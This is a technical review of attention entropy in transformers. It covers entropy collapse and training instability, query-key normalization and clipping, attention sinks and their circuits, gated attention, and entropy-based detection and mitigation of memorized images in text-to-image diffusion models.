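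Faults outside attention could also lead to collapse. When Xie and colleagues instead rounded the gradients of the feed-forward layers or the value matrices, the query weights still grew out of control and all four runs collapsed.

They also removed from each update the three directions in which the query and key matrices already stretched vectors most. The spectral norm of the query matrix then stayed between 11 and 15, and no run collapsed. When they instead removed an equally large part of the update in other directions, the norm reached at least 237, and two of four runs collapsed.

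Capping the attention scores just before the softmax fixed the training failure only if the cap also reduced the gradient flowing back to the queries and keys. If concentrated attention caused the failure by itself, the cap should have helped even without reducing that gradient. So in these models, low entropy looks more like a symptom of runaway query-key growth than the cause of the failure. It is less clear whether this also applies to instability from high learning rates, which is what Zhai and colleagues mostly studied.

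Large attention scores can also be more informative than entropy. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) made language models diverge by raising the learning rate or inserting random tokens into the training text. They trained 20 models per setting and recorded the largest attention score at step 1,000. Some runs diverged in settings where this score exceeded about 4,000 with high learning rates, or about 1,800 with noisy text. Entropy probably couldn't distinguish the two cases, because a score only 20 higher than every other already gives its token almost all the weight.

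### When low entropy is harmless

Suppose each of four tokens attends only to itself. Every row of attention weights has an entropy of 0, yet each token keeps its own information and the layer applies a linear transformation to it. If all four attend only to the first token, the entropy is again 0, but they all receive the same vector.

*Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2025) reports both patterns. The self-attending kind, which the paper calls benign collapse, occurred in models that trained normally. In malignant collapse, attention is both concentrated and low-rank, meaning that the rows for different tokens are nearly copies or combinations of a few patterns. Models with malignant collapse usually crashed. Average entropy is close to zero in both cases, so an alarm based on entropy alone would also flag healthy models.

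In the crashed models, almost all of the query-key matrix's strength, measured by its squared singular values, lay in fewer than ten directions, while in successful models it was spread over many. Qi and colleagues therefore shrink any training step that could increase a weight matrix's spectral norm by more than about 0.5%. Image and language models trained with this rule and no warmup performed about as well as ordinary models with warmup, while models trained with neither crashed.

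Attention normally becomes more selective as a model learns, but in *Learning Less Is More*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens too early in the upper layers of some language models, before the lower layers have learned anything stable to attend to. They cut the learning rate of the upper layers' query and key weights to a quarter early in training, which delayed sharp attention in those layers from 3% of the way through training to 20%. Final perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 26.8 to 26.3, and the models needed 13% less text to match the original loss. Halving the learning rate of the whole model instead raised perplexity to 31.4.

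The benefit almost vanished in a design modelled on Meta's Llama. Its feed-forward layers multiply two signals, and attention in its upper layers stayed more diffuse early in training anyway. None of these models diverged, so low entropy early in training can be a mild handicap rather than a sign that training is about to fail.

### Rank collapse

Rank collapse is a different failure, in which the vectors of all the tokens become nearly identical, so later layers can't distinguish them. It usually happens when attention is too spread out. If every token attends equally to all the others, entropy is at its maximum and every token receives the same average. Malignant collapse can also make tokens alike, but through concentrated attention, with every token copying from the same few sources. Zhai and colleagues, however, describe entropy collapse as leaving the attention matrix high-rank, so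 the two groups' descriptions of a collapsed model don't quite agree.

*Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) derives both failures from the model's random initial weights. Before training, attention scores behave like random draws from a bell curve, and larger initial query and key weights make the curve wider. For n unrelated token vectors of standard length, the critical standard deviation of the scores is √(2 ln n), or about 3.7 for 1,000 tokens. Attention is nearly uniform below this value, while above it a few tokens that happen to have high scores take a large share of the weight. The transition is sharp only for infinitely long texts.

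A model can start with nearly uniform attention and still train well if its residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, are strong enough to keep the tokens distinct. Giorlandino and Goldt tested the theory on a 60-layer language model. The model failed to train when initialized in the region of either rank collapse or entropy collapse, but learned when the initial weights were small and the residual connections were strong. Gradients tend to vanish in rank collapse, while Zhai and colleagues found that they tend to become very large in entropy collapse.

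Some rank collapse can persist in a model that trains without trouble. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (Masumura and Taki, 2025) reports that the most common cosine similarity between two tokens in a 24-layer GPT-2 was 1, both halfway through the network and in the last layer. Passing attention scores from one layer to the next made the tokens much more distinct and lowered perplexity from 20.9 to 19.6.

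### Limiting attention scores in large models

Developers of large models mostly control the scores rather than the entropy. The most common method is query-key normalization, which rescales each query and key to a standard length before multiplying them. According to *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), the open models OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 both use it. If each vector has d numbers and length √d, a score becomes √d cos θ, where θ is the angle between the query and the key. When d is 128, scores must lie between −11.3 and 11.3.

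That range still allows one token to receive more than six billion times the weight of another. Query-key normalization therefore permits entropy close to zero, but it prevents the scores from growing without limit. Its success is further evidence that this growth is a more important problem than low entropy. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reproduced the instability in small models by raising the learning rate, and found that normalization prevented it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, normalization stopped every divergence caused by noisy text, even at a noise level where all 20 unnormalized runs had failed.

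Some forms of normalization still let attention scores grow. Many versions multiply the normalized vectors by learned factors, which can grow during training. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) describes this problem in a model for tables of data, and NVIDIA removed the factors from the released version. Normalizing all the heads of a layer together, as OLMo 3 does, can also let a few heads develop very large scores. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) found that normalizing each head separately suppressed this growth.

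Normalization also discards information about the lengths of queries and keys. A long query sharpens a token's attention, much like a lower temperature for that token alone, and a long key makes a token's scores more extreme. To test whether small models use these lengths, Tao and colleagues shuffled the key lengths among tokens. The loss rose by 0.19 in a standard model and by only 0.0001 in a normalized one. However, losing the information seems to do little harm. At 7 billion parameters, the two designs had almost the same validation loss, 2.89 and 2.90, and an alternative that limits the scores while preserving information about length reached 2.86.

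Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with score clipping, which records the largest attention score in each head during training and scales down that head's query and key weights only if the score exceeds a threshold. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in the loss. There was no unclipped run of that size for comparison. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) compared clipping directly with normalization by training models with 400 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, and normalization gave a lower loss throughout.

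Clipping requires knowing the largest score, which is hard to obtain in a large training run because fast attention software such as FlashAttention processes the scores in small blocks and never stores the full table. Reading out the maximum means modifying the software or repeating part of the calculation. Computing attention entropy is difficult for the same reason. Huang and colleagues instead monitor how the query and key weights change, which doesn't require the scores. In one run with a deliberate rounding fault, the changes became abnormal about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise.

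## Attention sinks and what they do to entropy

Many language models give most of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that 46% of attention heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters gave it at least 80% of their attention on average. The share was 73% at 70 billion parameters and 78% at 405 billion. When a head gives the first of 1,000 tokens at least 80% of its attention, its entropy is at most 1.88 nats, compared with a maximum of 6.91 for uniform attention. The average attention entropy of a large model therefore depends heavily on how much attention the first token receives.

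### Dropping the first tokens

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, came across attention sinks while trying to run chatbots on endless conversations. A language model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and the cache grows with the conversation. Limiting the cache to the most recent tokens made the models' predictions collapse as soon as the first few tokens dropped out, even when those tokens were thousands of words back.

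The researchers gave Llama-2-13B a book of 65,000 tokens and a cache with room for 1,024.

| Contents of the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The 1,024 most recent tokens | 5,158 |
| The first 4 tokens and the 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first tokens, and the 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

Line breaks worked almost as well as the original tokens, so the position of these tokens matters much more than their meaning. Xiao and colleagues named them attention sinks. With a larger cache, dropping them raised perplexity from 9.6 to 3,360 in Llama-2-7B, but only from 12.1 to 17.9 in Falcon-7B.

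Keeping the first four tokens in the cache permanently let several models run stably over 4 million tokens. The models still can't use anything that has left the cache, so this doesn't give them a longer memory.

Softmax normalization explains much of the collapse. If a sink holds 0.8 of a head's attention, deleting it multiplies every other weight by five. The ratios between the remaining weights don't change, but if the sink's value vector was close to zero, the head's output also becomes about five times as large. This happens in many heads at once, and such outputs never occurred in training. Serrano and Smith found that deleting the item with the most attention rarely changed a text classifier's decision. In a language model, the same kind of deletion can ruin the predictions, even though the deleted token carries almost no information.

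### Focused or diffuse?

If a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token and spreads the other 0.2 evenly over 100 tokens, its entropy is 1.42 nats, about the same as an even split over four tokens. If the first token is left out and the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to one, the entropy is ln 100, or 4.61 nats, the maximum for 100 tokens. Including the sink in the calculation therefore makes the head look focused, even though it spreads the rest of its attention evenly.

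If s is the sink's share of the attention, the entropy splits exactly into two parts:

H = [−s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s)] + (1 − s) H_rest,

where H_rest is the entropy of the remaining weights after rescaling. The part in square brackets depends only on the sink's share. In the example it is 0.50 nats, and the second part is 0.2 × 4.61, or 0.92.

A change in entropy can therefore come entirely from the sink. If the sink's share of attention falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the head still spreads the rest evenly over the other 100 tokens, the entropy rises from 1.42 to 3.44 nats. Someone who saw only the total entropy might wrongly conclude that the head had become less selective among those 100 tokens.

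Sinks also change how text length affects entropy. If the sink's share of attention, s, stays fixed and the rest is spread uniformly, normalized entropy approaches 1 − s rather than 1 as the text grows. But *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that sinks tend to weaken on longer inputs, which would raise entropy further.

Leaving out the sink isn't always better. When 0.99 of a head's attention goes to the sink, rescaling multiplies the remaining 0.01 by 100, and H_rest describes weights that may have almost no effect on the output. Reporting s and H_rest separately avoids both problems. The same ambiguity affects image generators whose prompts begin with a start token, and error detectors that use sinks as a signal.

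### A place to rest

The most common explanation for sinks is that softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to one even when nothing in the text is relevant, so the head puts the weight on a token where it has little effect on the output. The first token is suited to this because every later token can attend to it.

Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. The head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token, a special token that marks the beginning of the text. Its entropy is low in both cases, but it makes a large update in the first and almost none in the second, because the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token has the shortest.

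*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* also found, more generally, that the first token's keys and values are much shorter than those of other tokens. The first token still attracts attention because its keys point in nearly the same direction as most queries, and a dot product depends on the angle between vectors as well as their lengths. In effect, the keys add a roughly constant bonus to the first token's attention score.

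### A guard against over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also help keep token vectors distinct. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing makes their vectors alike, as in rank collapse. A sink slows this mixing by absorbing attention.

They derive a bound on how much a change in one token can affect another token's final vector. Up to a constant, the bound is found by multiplying the attention weights along each path through the layers, with an allowance for residual connections, and adding up the products for all paths. If a sink takes 0.8 of the attention in every layer, a path that passes through ordinary tokens in two attention steps can contribute at most 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. The bound treats the attention weights as fixed, so it ignores any change in them.

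One experiment tested this by changing a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracking the effect on the other tokens' vectors. The change spread much further without the start token. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because removing the start token can break a model altogether, and a broken model may spread changes more widely for other reasons. In one small model trained with a fixed start token for the same study, removing the token raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

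Their training experiments avoid this problem. The models each had about 120 million parameters and were trained on the same total amount of text, but the length of the individual texts varied between models. Sinks were almost absent with texts of 128 tokens and much more common with longer ones, although all the models reached similar losses. The theory that sinks reduce mixing predicts this pattern. So does the explanation that heads need somewhere to put attention when nothing is relevant, since a longer text contains more that a head should ignore. The two accounts are compatible, because a head that attends mostly to a sink also mixes less.

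### Resting and broadcasting

A head that attends to a sink can still affect token representations. If the sink's value vector has ordinary length, the head adds nearly the same vector to every token that attends to the sink. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues call this broadcasting in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026).

The head in the earlier example, which puts 0.8 of its attention on the sink, outputs 0.8 times the sink's value vector plus 0.2 times the average of the other value vectors. If the sink's value vector is zero, only the small second term remains and the head contributes little. If it is as long as the others, the first term usually dominates and the head broadcasts the sink's value vector. The attention weights and the entropy, 1.42 nats, are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires the value vectors.

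Fesser and colleagues prove an upper bound on the length of a resting sink's value vector. If the sink receives at least 1 − ε of the attention, the head's output has length at most δ, and every value vector has length at most V, then the sink's value vector has length at most (δ + εV) / (1 − ε). For example, if the sink receives 90% of the attention, the output has length at most 0.05, and V is 1, the bound is about 0.17.

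They found both kinds of sink in DINOv2, a family of vision transformers. In the largest model, resting sinks occurred mainly in the early and middle layers and had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Broadcasting sinks occurred mainly in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length, and gave nearly the same update to every image patch. The researchers then intervened on the sinks and measured how much the final patch vectors changed.

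| Intervention | Resting sinks | Broadcasting sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value vector to zero | Little change | Large change |
| Use a sink's value vector from another image | Little change | Fairly small change |
| Use an ordinary patch's value vector | Large change | Large change |
| Block attention to the sink | Large change | Large change |

The first row is good causal evidence for the distinction. The second row complicates the idea of broadcasting. If a sink from another image works nearly as well, the shared vector probably contains little information about the image, and may be closer to a constant that the later layers depend on.

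These experiments cover only vision transformers, where every patch can attend to every other. In most language models, the first token can attend only to itself. If it is always the same start token, its value vector in a given head is the same for every text, so it can pass a constant to later tokens but not a summary of them. Sinks later in the text don't have this limitation.

### Very large activations

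Sink tokens usually have massive activations, meaning that a few numbers in their vectors are far larger than the rest. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* that sinks are a by-product of these activations, and trace the cause to the first token having no earlier tokens to attend to. In Llama-2-7B, this process has four steps.

1. The first token attends only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector. Later tokens receive averages of several value vectors, which vary less.
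2. A few neurons in the second feed-forward layer have exceptionally large weights and respond strongly to the first token's unaveraged vector.
3. These neurons write to only a few coordinates, which become enormous. After normalization in the next layer, one coordinate of the first token's vector is 263 times the average size.
4. That coordinate largely determines the first token's key. In many heads the key points in the same direction as most queries, so its attention scores are high.

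Li and colleagues turned a later token into a sink by recreating the first token's conditions. The token at index 10 became a sink when they prevented it from attending to earlier tokens. It also became one when they amplified the difference between its attention output and the average value vector. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not work, so the output vector's length alone isn't the cause.

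This account explains why sinks form at the first token better than it explains why training keeps them. Sinks can also persist without such large activations. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with learned gates that could shrink the value vectors. The average of each layer's largest activation fell from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention, compared with 46.7% in the original.

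Entropy also affects the size of a head's output through the same averaging effect. If the value vectors are uncorrelated and each has variance σ², the output has variance σ² Σaⱼ² = σ² e^(−H₂), where H₂ is the Rényi entropy of order 2. Splitting attention evenly over four tokens therefore gives the output a quarter of the variance it would have if the head attended to only one. Li and colleagues saw this pattern in the second layer of Llama-2-7B, where heads with low entropy had the most variable outputs. The pattern may not hold after sinks appear, because a head that attends mostly to a token with a small value vector has both low entropy and a small output.

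### A proof that some tasks require sinks

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax attention can't perform a certain task without a sink. Each input has a start token, one trigger token at a random position, and ordinary tokens with random content. The model must output the average of all the tokens so far except the start token when it reaches the trigger, and zero everywhere else. The task is a simplified version of what the apostrophe head does.

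The theorem for a model with one attention layer assumes a fixed input length and content drawn from a distribution with bounded density. If the model's worst-case error is small enough, then with probability as close to 1 as desired, every position other than the trigger puts nearly all its attention on the start token.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a position that should output zero gives substantial attention to ordinary tokens. Attention weights can't be negative, and the output must also stay near zero for shorter versions of the input, so the value matrix has to map these tokens to nearly zero. But the trigger position uses the same value matrix to compute its average. Two inputs that differ only in one of these tokens would therefore produce nearly the same output at the trigger, although the correct averages differ.

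With several layers, the result guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position other than the trigger. The theorems also cover only single-head attention layers without feed-forward layers, although Ran-Milo found sinks in small trained models with several heads and residual connections. In a model with four layers and four heads per layer, at least one head had no sink.

Attention doesn't need a sink if its weights don't have to sum to one. ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero and doesn't require the weights to sum to one, so it can output zero by giving every token a weight of zero. Ran-Milo proves that ReLU attention can solve the task exactly with no attention on the start token, and the trained ReLU models developed no sinks.

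In this task, a softmax head's entropy is near zero at every position where the head does nothing, and it rises at the trigger, where the head averages the text. Low entropy in this head is therefore a sign of inactivity rather than selective processing.

### The circuit in GPT-2

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) explains how one trained model, the smallest GPT-2 (2019, 124 million parameters), builds its sink. The theorem doesn't cover this. GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each token to mark its position. It also adds a learned vector, the query bias, to every query, which raises or lowers a given token's attention score by the same amount for every query.

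The first feed-forward layer gives the first position's vector three huge coordinates. The key matrices map these coordinates to a key that aligns with the query bias, so the first token gets a high score from queries at any position. The researchers disrupted parts of this circuit on 300 short passages of prose, mathematics and code.

| Intervention | Average attention to the first token |
|---|---|
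| None | 0.563 |
| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 0.017 |
| Remove the three coordinates from the key matrices | 0.367 |
| Remove three random coordinates instead | 0.563 |
| Erase the first token's identity but keep its position | 0.561 |

The last two rows are controls, and they make the evidence convincing for this model. The sink depends almost entirely on position rather than on the word itself. Removing the query bias or the three coordinates still leaves some attention on the sink, so other parts of the model must contribute too.

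But not all models can form sinks this way, because sinks also occur in models without query biases, models without feed-forward layers, and models without any position vectors. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures form sinks through different circuits. If a developer removes one component before training, the model may still form a sink using other components.

### Secondary sinks

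Excluding the first token from an entropy calculation doesn't always exclude every sink. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for sinks that appear only partway through the network. They gave models from 11 families long solutions to math problems and searched for tokens whose vectors came to point in almost the same direction as the first token's.

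These secondary sinks appeared almost entirely in Alibaba's Qwen models and models built on them, but not in Llama 3.1, CodeLlama or Mathstral. On the same 30 solutions, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen had 75 secondary sinks, while Qwen3-32B had 33,727. In the DeepSeek model, the affected tokens, often digits, spaces or line breaks, looked normal until layer 22, where a feed-forward layer turned them into sinks.

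Secondary sinks take less attention than the first token and last for 2 to 22 layers. They tend to emerge where the first token's sink is weakest, so they may compensate for that weakness, but Wong and colleagues didn't test how removing them affects the model's answers. The length of the training texts may also affect where sinks form. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found that sinks were less confined to the first position in small Pythia models trained on texts of about 8,000 tokens.

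Detecting sinks by attention alone is risky. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives high attention but carries little information. A common test checks only whether the total attention a token receives exceeds some multiple of the average. One study cited in the survey set the multiple at 1,000. Each token's attention weights sum to 1, so the average total received is also 1, and no token in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer could exceed that threshold. A lower threshold finds sinks in shorter texts but may also flag a word that receives high attention because it is relevant to many tokens.

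### Giving the model an explicit sink

One way to manage sinks is to provide one on purpose. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model with a learned sink token at the start of every text. In streaming, the model reached a perplexity of 18.01 while keeping only that token from the start of the text in its cache, about the same as an ordinary model that kept its first two tokens. Without the sink token in the cache, perplexity rose to 1,235, because the model had come to depend on that token as its sink.

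OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, go further and remove the token. According to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, each head learns a single number b, which enters only the denominator of the softmax:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₖ exp(sₖ)).

The weights on real tokens can now add up to less than one. In every head, the remaining weight has no value vector, so it adds nothing to the output, though b is the same for all queries.

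The learned term also makes entropy ambiguous, because the recorded weights no longer sum to 1. If the term takes 0.8 of the attention and the other 0.2 is spread evenly over 100 tokens, applying the entropy formula to the recorded weights gives 1.24 nats. Counting the missing 0.8 as one more token gives 1.42 nats, and rescaling the recorded weights to sum to 1 gives 4.61. A comparison between gpt-oss and an ordinary model means little unless it uses the same convention for both.

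### Gated attention

Qiu and colleagues, most of them on Alibaba's Qwen team, removed the sink by adding a gate after each attention head. The gate multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model learns to compute from the current token. When a head's output isn't useful, the gate can reduce it to near zero, whatever the attention weights are. They compared several gates in models with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens.

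| Gate on the output of attention | Attention to the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.03 |
| Separate for each head | 4.8% | 5.76 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.80 |
| Separate, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.90 |

Separate gates nearly eliminated the sink and gave the best predictions. Adding a similar number of parameters as extra query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.95, so the extra parameters don't explain the gain. Removing the sink doesn't explain most of it either, because the shared gate achieved about five-sixths of the improvement with a sink of 30.1%, and the gate that never fell below 0.5 achieved nearly half with the sink almost intact. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the nonlinear step that the gate adds between the value matrix and the output projection.

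Results on long texts are similarly mixed. After training on texts of 32,000 tokens, gated and ordinary models scored almost the same at that length on RULER, a test of long-context skills (79.8 and 79.5). The researchers then extended the models to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, a method that rescales how a model represents position. At that length, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. The extension also lowered scores at 32,000 tokens, to 72.9 for the gated model and 37.9 for the ordinary one.

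So the sink did little harm at the trained length, but the ordinary model performed poorly after the position encoding changed. Qiu and colleagues suggest that its sinks couldn't adapt to the new encoding, but they have no rigorous explanation. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) also points out that the evidence covers only up to 128,000 tokens and 15 billion parameters, which is less than the models now in use.

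Gating may also replace one kind of sink with another. In a vision transformer, Fesser and colleagues found that gating reduced resting sinks from 0.25 per image to none but increased broadcasting sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. They then added a separate path for sharing information across the image and penalized the use of attention for this purpose. Combined with gating, these changes cut broadcasting sinks to 0.53 per image, and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, was 60.6%, compared with 60.2% for the original model. Without gating, the added path and penalty left the fewest broadcasting sinks, 0.04 per image, but accuracy fell to 54.9%.

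Changes to the softmax have also had mixed results. Li and colleagues replaced it with a sigmoid, which gives each token an independent weight between 0 and 1. This greatly weakened the sinks in a model of 152 million parameters, but the model learned more slowly and predicted less well. Keeping the softmax and rescaling each head's output to a standard size also weakened the sinks, and it lowered the validation loss from 2.78 to 2.74.

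An idle head in a gated model can have any attention entropy. In an ordinary model, an idle head usually concentrates its attention on a sink, which lowers its entropy, but a gated head can spread its attention evenly and close its gate. An entropy threshold tuned on an ordinary model may therefore fail on a gated one, even if the two models behave alike.

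## Memorized images and cross-attention entropy

Text-to-image models sometimes reproduce pictures from their training data, which can infringe copyright or reveal private images. *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) used attention entropy to detect the prompts that cause this, with an AUROC above 0.99. In the main model studied, these prompts had lower entropy than ordinary ones at the start of generation and higher entropy at the end, a reversal explained by an attention sink.

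### How an image model reads its prompt

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step, often 50 times, until an image remains. Stable Diffusion, the open model used in nearly all of this research, uses a network called a U-Net to predict the noise. At each step the U-Net makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the model amplifies the difference between them so that the image follows the prompt more closely.

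The prompt enters the U-Net through 16 cross-attention layers, each with several heads. The queries come from positions in the image, and the keys and values come from the prompt's tokens, so each image position receives a weighted average of the prompt's value vectors.

A text encoder called CLIP first turns the prompt into 77 vectors: a start token, the words, an end token, and padding to fill the remaining places. CLIP processes the tokens from left to right, so the start token's vector contains nothing about the prompt. The end and padding vectors can reflect all of it, and Ren and colleagues call these tokens summary tokens.

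### What counts as a memorized image

Researchers usually measure copying with SSCD, a network trained to recognize copies of images. They often count an output as memorized if its SSCD similarity to a training image exceeds 0.5. Most studies start from prompts that Ryan Webster collected in 2023, including 500 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. In verbatim memorization, which some of these prompts cause, the output reproduces a training image almost exactly. In template memorization, the output closely follows training images but may differ in color or style.

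Models are more likely to memorize images that appear many times in the training data. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed duplicates from its training data, and most of its remaining memorization is template memorization.

### Why the sign changes

With ordinary prompts, Ren and colleagues found that the start token received more than 80% of the attention on average at every step, and that its share grew toward the end. The prompt's words matter mostly in the early steps, which determine what the picture contains. Later steps mainly remove noise. With memorized prompts, the start token received little attention, and a few "trigger" tokens received most of it throughout.

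The following invented numbers reproduce the pattern. With a memorized prompt, one trigger token receives 0.7 of the attention, and the start token and two other tokens receive 0.1 each. With an ordinary prompt, the start token receives 0.80 at the first step and 0.95 near the end, and the other tokens share the rest equally.

| Prompt | Entropy (nats) | Entropy without the start token |
|---|---|---|
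| Memorized, any step | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Ordinary, first step | 1.37 | 4.33 |
| Ordinary, near the end | 0.42 | 4.33 |

When the start token is excluded, attention is more concentrated for the memorized prompt than for the ordinary prompt at every step. When the start token is included, the memorized prompt has lower entropy at the first step, where the ordinary prompt's attention is still spread over many words, and higher entropy near the end, where the ordinary prompt's attention is concentrated on the start token.

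Ren and colleagues observed this reversal in Stable Diffusion 1.4. In version 2.0, memorized prompts seem to have had higher entropy from the beginning. Later papers often mention only one side of the result. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026), for example, describes it as lower entropy for memorized prompts, the opposite of what Ren and colleagues found in the late steps.

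Ren and colleagues also average the attention over all layers, heads and image positions before computing the entropy, so the entropy partly measures how much the attention differs across them. For example, with the prompt "Two dogs playing on the grass", some parts of the image may attend to "dogs" and others to "grass".

### Two detection scores

The late-step score, D, uses the last fifth of the steps:

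D = mean(Eₜ) + mean(|Eₜˢᵘᵐ − E_Tˢᵘᵐ|).

Steps count down from T to 0, Eₜ is the entropy at step t, and Eₜˢᵘᵐ sums only the summary tokens' terms in the entropy formula. Ren and colleagues include the second mean because attention to summary tokens fades more slowly with memorized prompts. But slower fading should make this mean smaller for memorized prompts, which works against the first mean. The score's accuracy therefore probably comes mostly from the late-step entropy itself.

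The single-step score is the entropy of the fourth cross-attention layer at the first step. It can flag a prompt before the model generates an image. Computing it takes 0.12 seconds in Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 1.75 seconds for D.

| Score | Version | AUROC | Memorized prompts caught at 3% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late-step (D) | 1.4 | above 0.999 | 99.7% |
| Late-step (D) | 2.0 | 0.978 | 88.1% |
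| Single-step | 1.4 | 0.993 | 98.0% |
| Single-step | 2.0 | 0.997 | 97.7% |

These results are excellent, but the comparison set was only 500 ordinary prompts written by GPT-4, so a false-alarm rate of 3% amounts to 15 false alarms. If memorized prompts are rare in practice, most alarms would still be false. Ren and colleagues also seem to have chosen the fourth layer using the same prompts they tested it on, which would inflate the single-step score.

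The source of the ordinary prompts may matter more. Webster's prompts are web captions, such as "Mothers influence on her young hippo", while the ordinary prompts were written by GPT-4 in a different style. Prompt length alone changes how many of the 77 token positions contain padding. A detector could score well partly by recognizing these differences.

Three papers report results on a more varied set of 500 ordinary prompts, including photo captions and prompts from users of image generators. *Broken Memories* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reran D with the original code. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also tested an entropy detector from Ren and colleagues. *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (Asthana and Belagiannis, 2026) compared detectors that don't need to generate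 an image, and took its figures for the entropy method from a 2025 study by Jeon and colleagues. The last two columns give the share of memorized prompts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Comparison | Version | AUROC of entropy | Caught by entropy | Caught by the newer detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1.4 | 0.966 | 62% | 90% |
| Huang and colleagues | 2.1 | 0.934 | 46% | 84% |
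| Lian and colleagues | 1.4 | 0.957 | 43% | 78% |
| Lian and colleagues | 2.0 | 0.848 | 11% | 54% |
| Asthana and Belagiannis | 1.4 | 0.846 | 12% | 94% |
| Asthana and Belagiannis | 2.0 | 0.848 | 0% | 79% |

Entropy still predicts memorization, but much less reliably than the original results suggested, probably because the tests used different ordinary prompts. The tests may also differ in other details. A simpler signal from Wen and colleagues (2024), which measures how much the prompt changes the predicted noise, outperformed entropy. In Huang and colleagues' test on version 1.4, it caught 91% of memorized prompts with a 1% false alarm rate.

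### Redirecting attention

To prevent copying, Ren and colleagues change the attention scores before the softmax. They set the scores of all summary tokens to minus infinity, which gives those tokens zero weight, and multiply the start token's score by a factor C between 1.1 and 1.25. If the start token's score is positive, its weight grows and the weights of the remaining words shrink.

Average similarity to the training images fell from 0.7 to between 0.25 and 0.3. The generated images also became more varied and closer in distribution to real pictures, probably because memorized prompts tend to produce near-identical outputs.

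They also used entropy during training, as a signal rather than a control, by discarding examples whose entropy exceeded a threshold. They fine-tuned a model on 200 image-caption pairs repeated 50 times each, mixed with 20,000 ordinary pairs. Discarding high-entropy examples reduced similarity to about 0.2 with little effect on how well images matched their prompts.

### Entropy or particular tokens?

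The change to the scores could work because it alters the entropy, or because it reduces the model's attention to the tokens that trigger the copy. Attention to those tokens can fall sharply while the entropy barely changes. In the memorized example above, suppose the start token's score is 10 and C is 1.25. The score rises to 12.5, which multiplies its exponential by about 12. The start token's weight rises from 0.10 to 0.58 and the trigger token's weight falls from 0.70 to 0.33, but the entropy rises only from 0.94 to 0.97.

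In a token-removal test, Ren and colleagues generated an image, then repeated the generation from the same starting noise while blocking tokens one at a time, from the least attended to the most attended. They never blocked the start token. With ordinary prompts, the image soon began to change. With memorized prompts, it hardly changed even after they had blocked 60% of the tokens, then changed quickly once they had blocked more than 90%. The memorized images therefore depended on the few tokens with the most attention. Comparing these results with a test that removed the most attended tokens first would have strengthened this conclusion.

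The ablation tested each half of the method alone. Masking the summary tokens left some memorized images intact, and so did enlarging the start token's score with C at 1.25. Raising C to 2 without the mask prevented copying but could lose details specified in the prompt, such as the appearance of a named celebrity. These results come from a handful of example images. They suggest that different copies depend on different tokens, and that a large enough C prevents copying by weakening the influence of the whole prompt.

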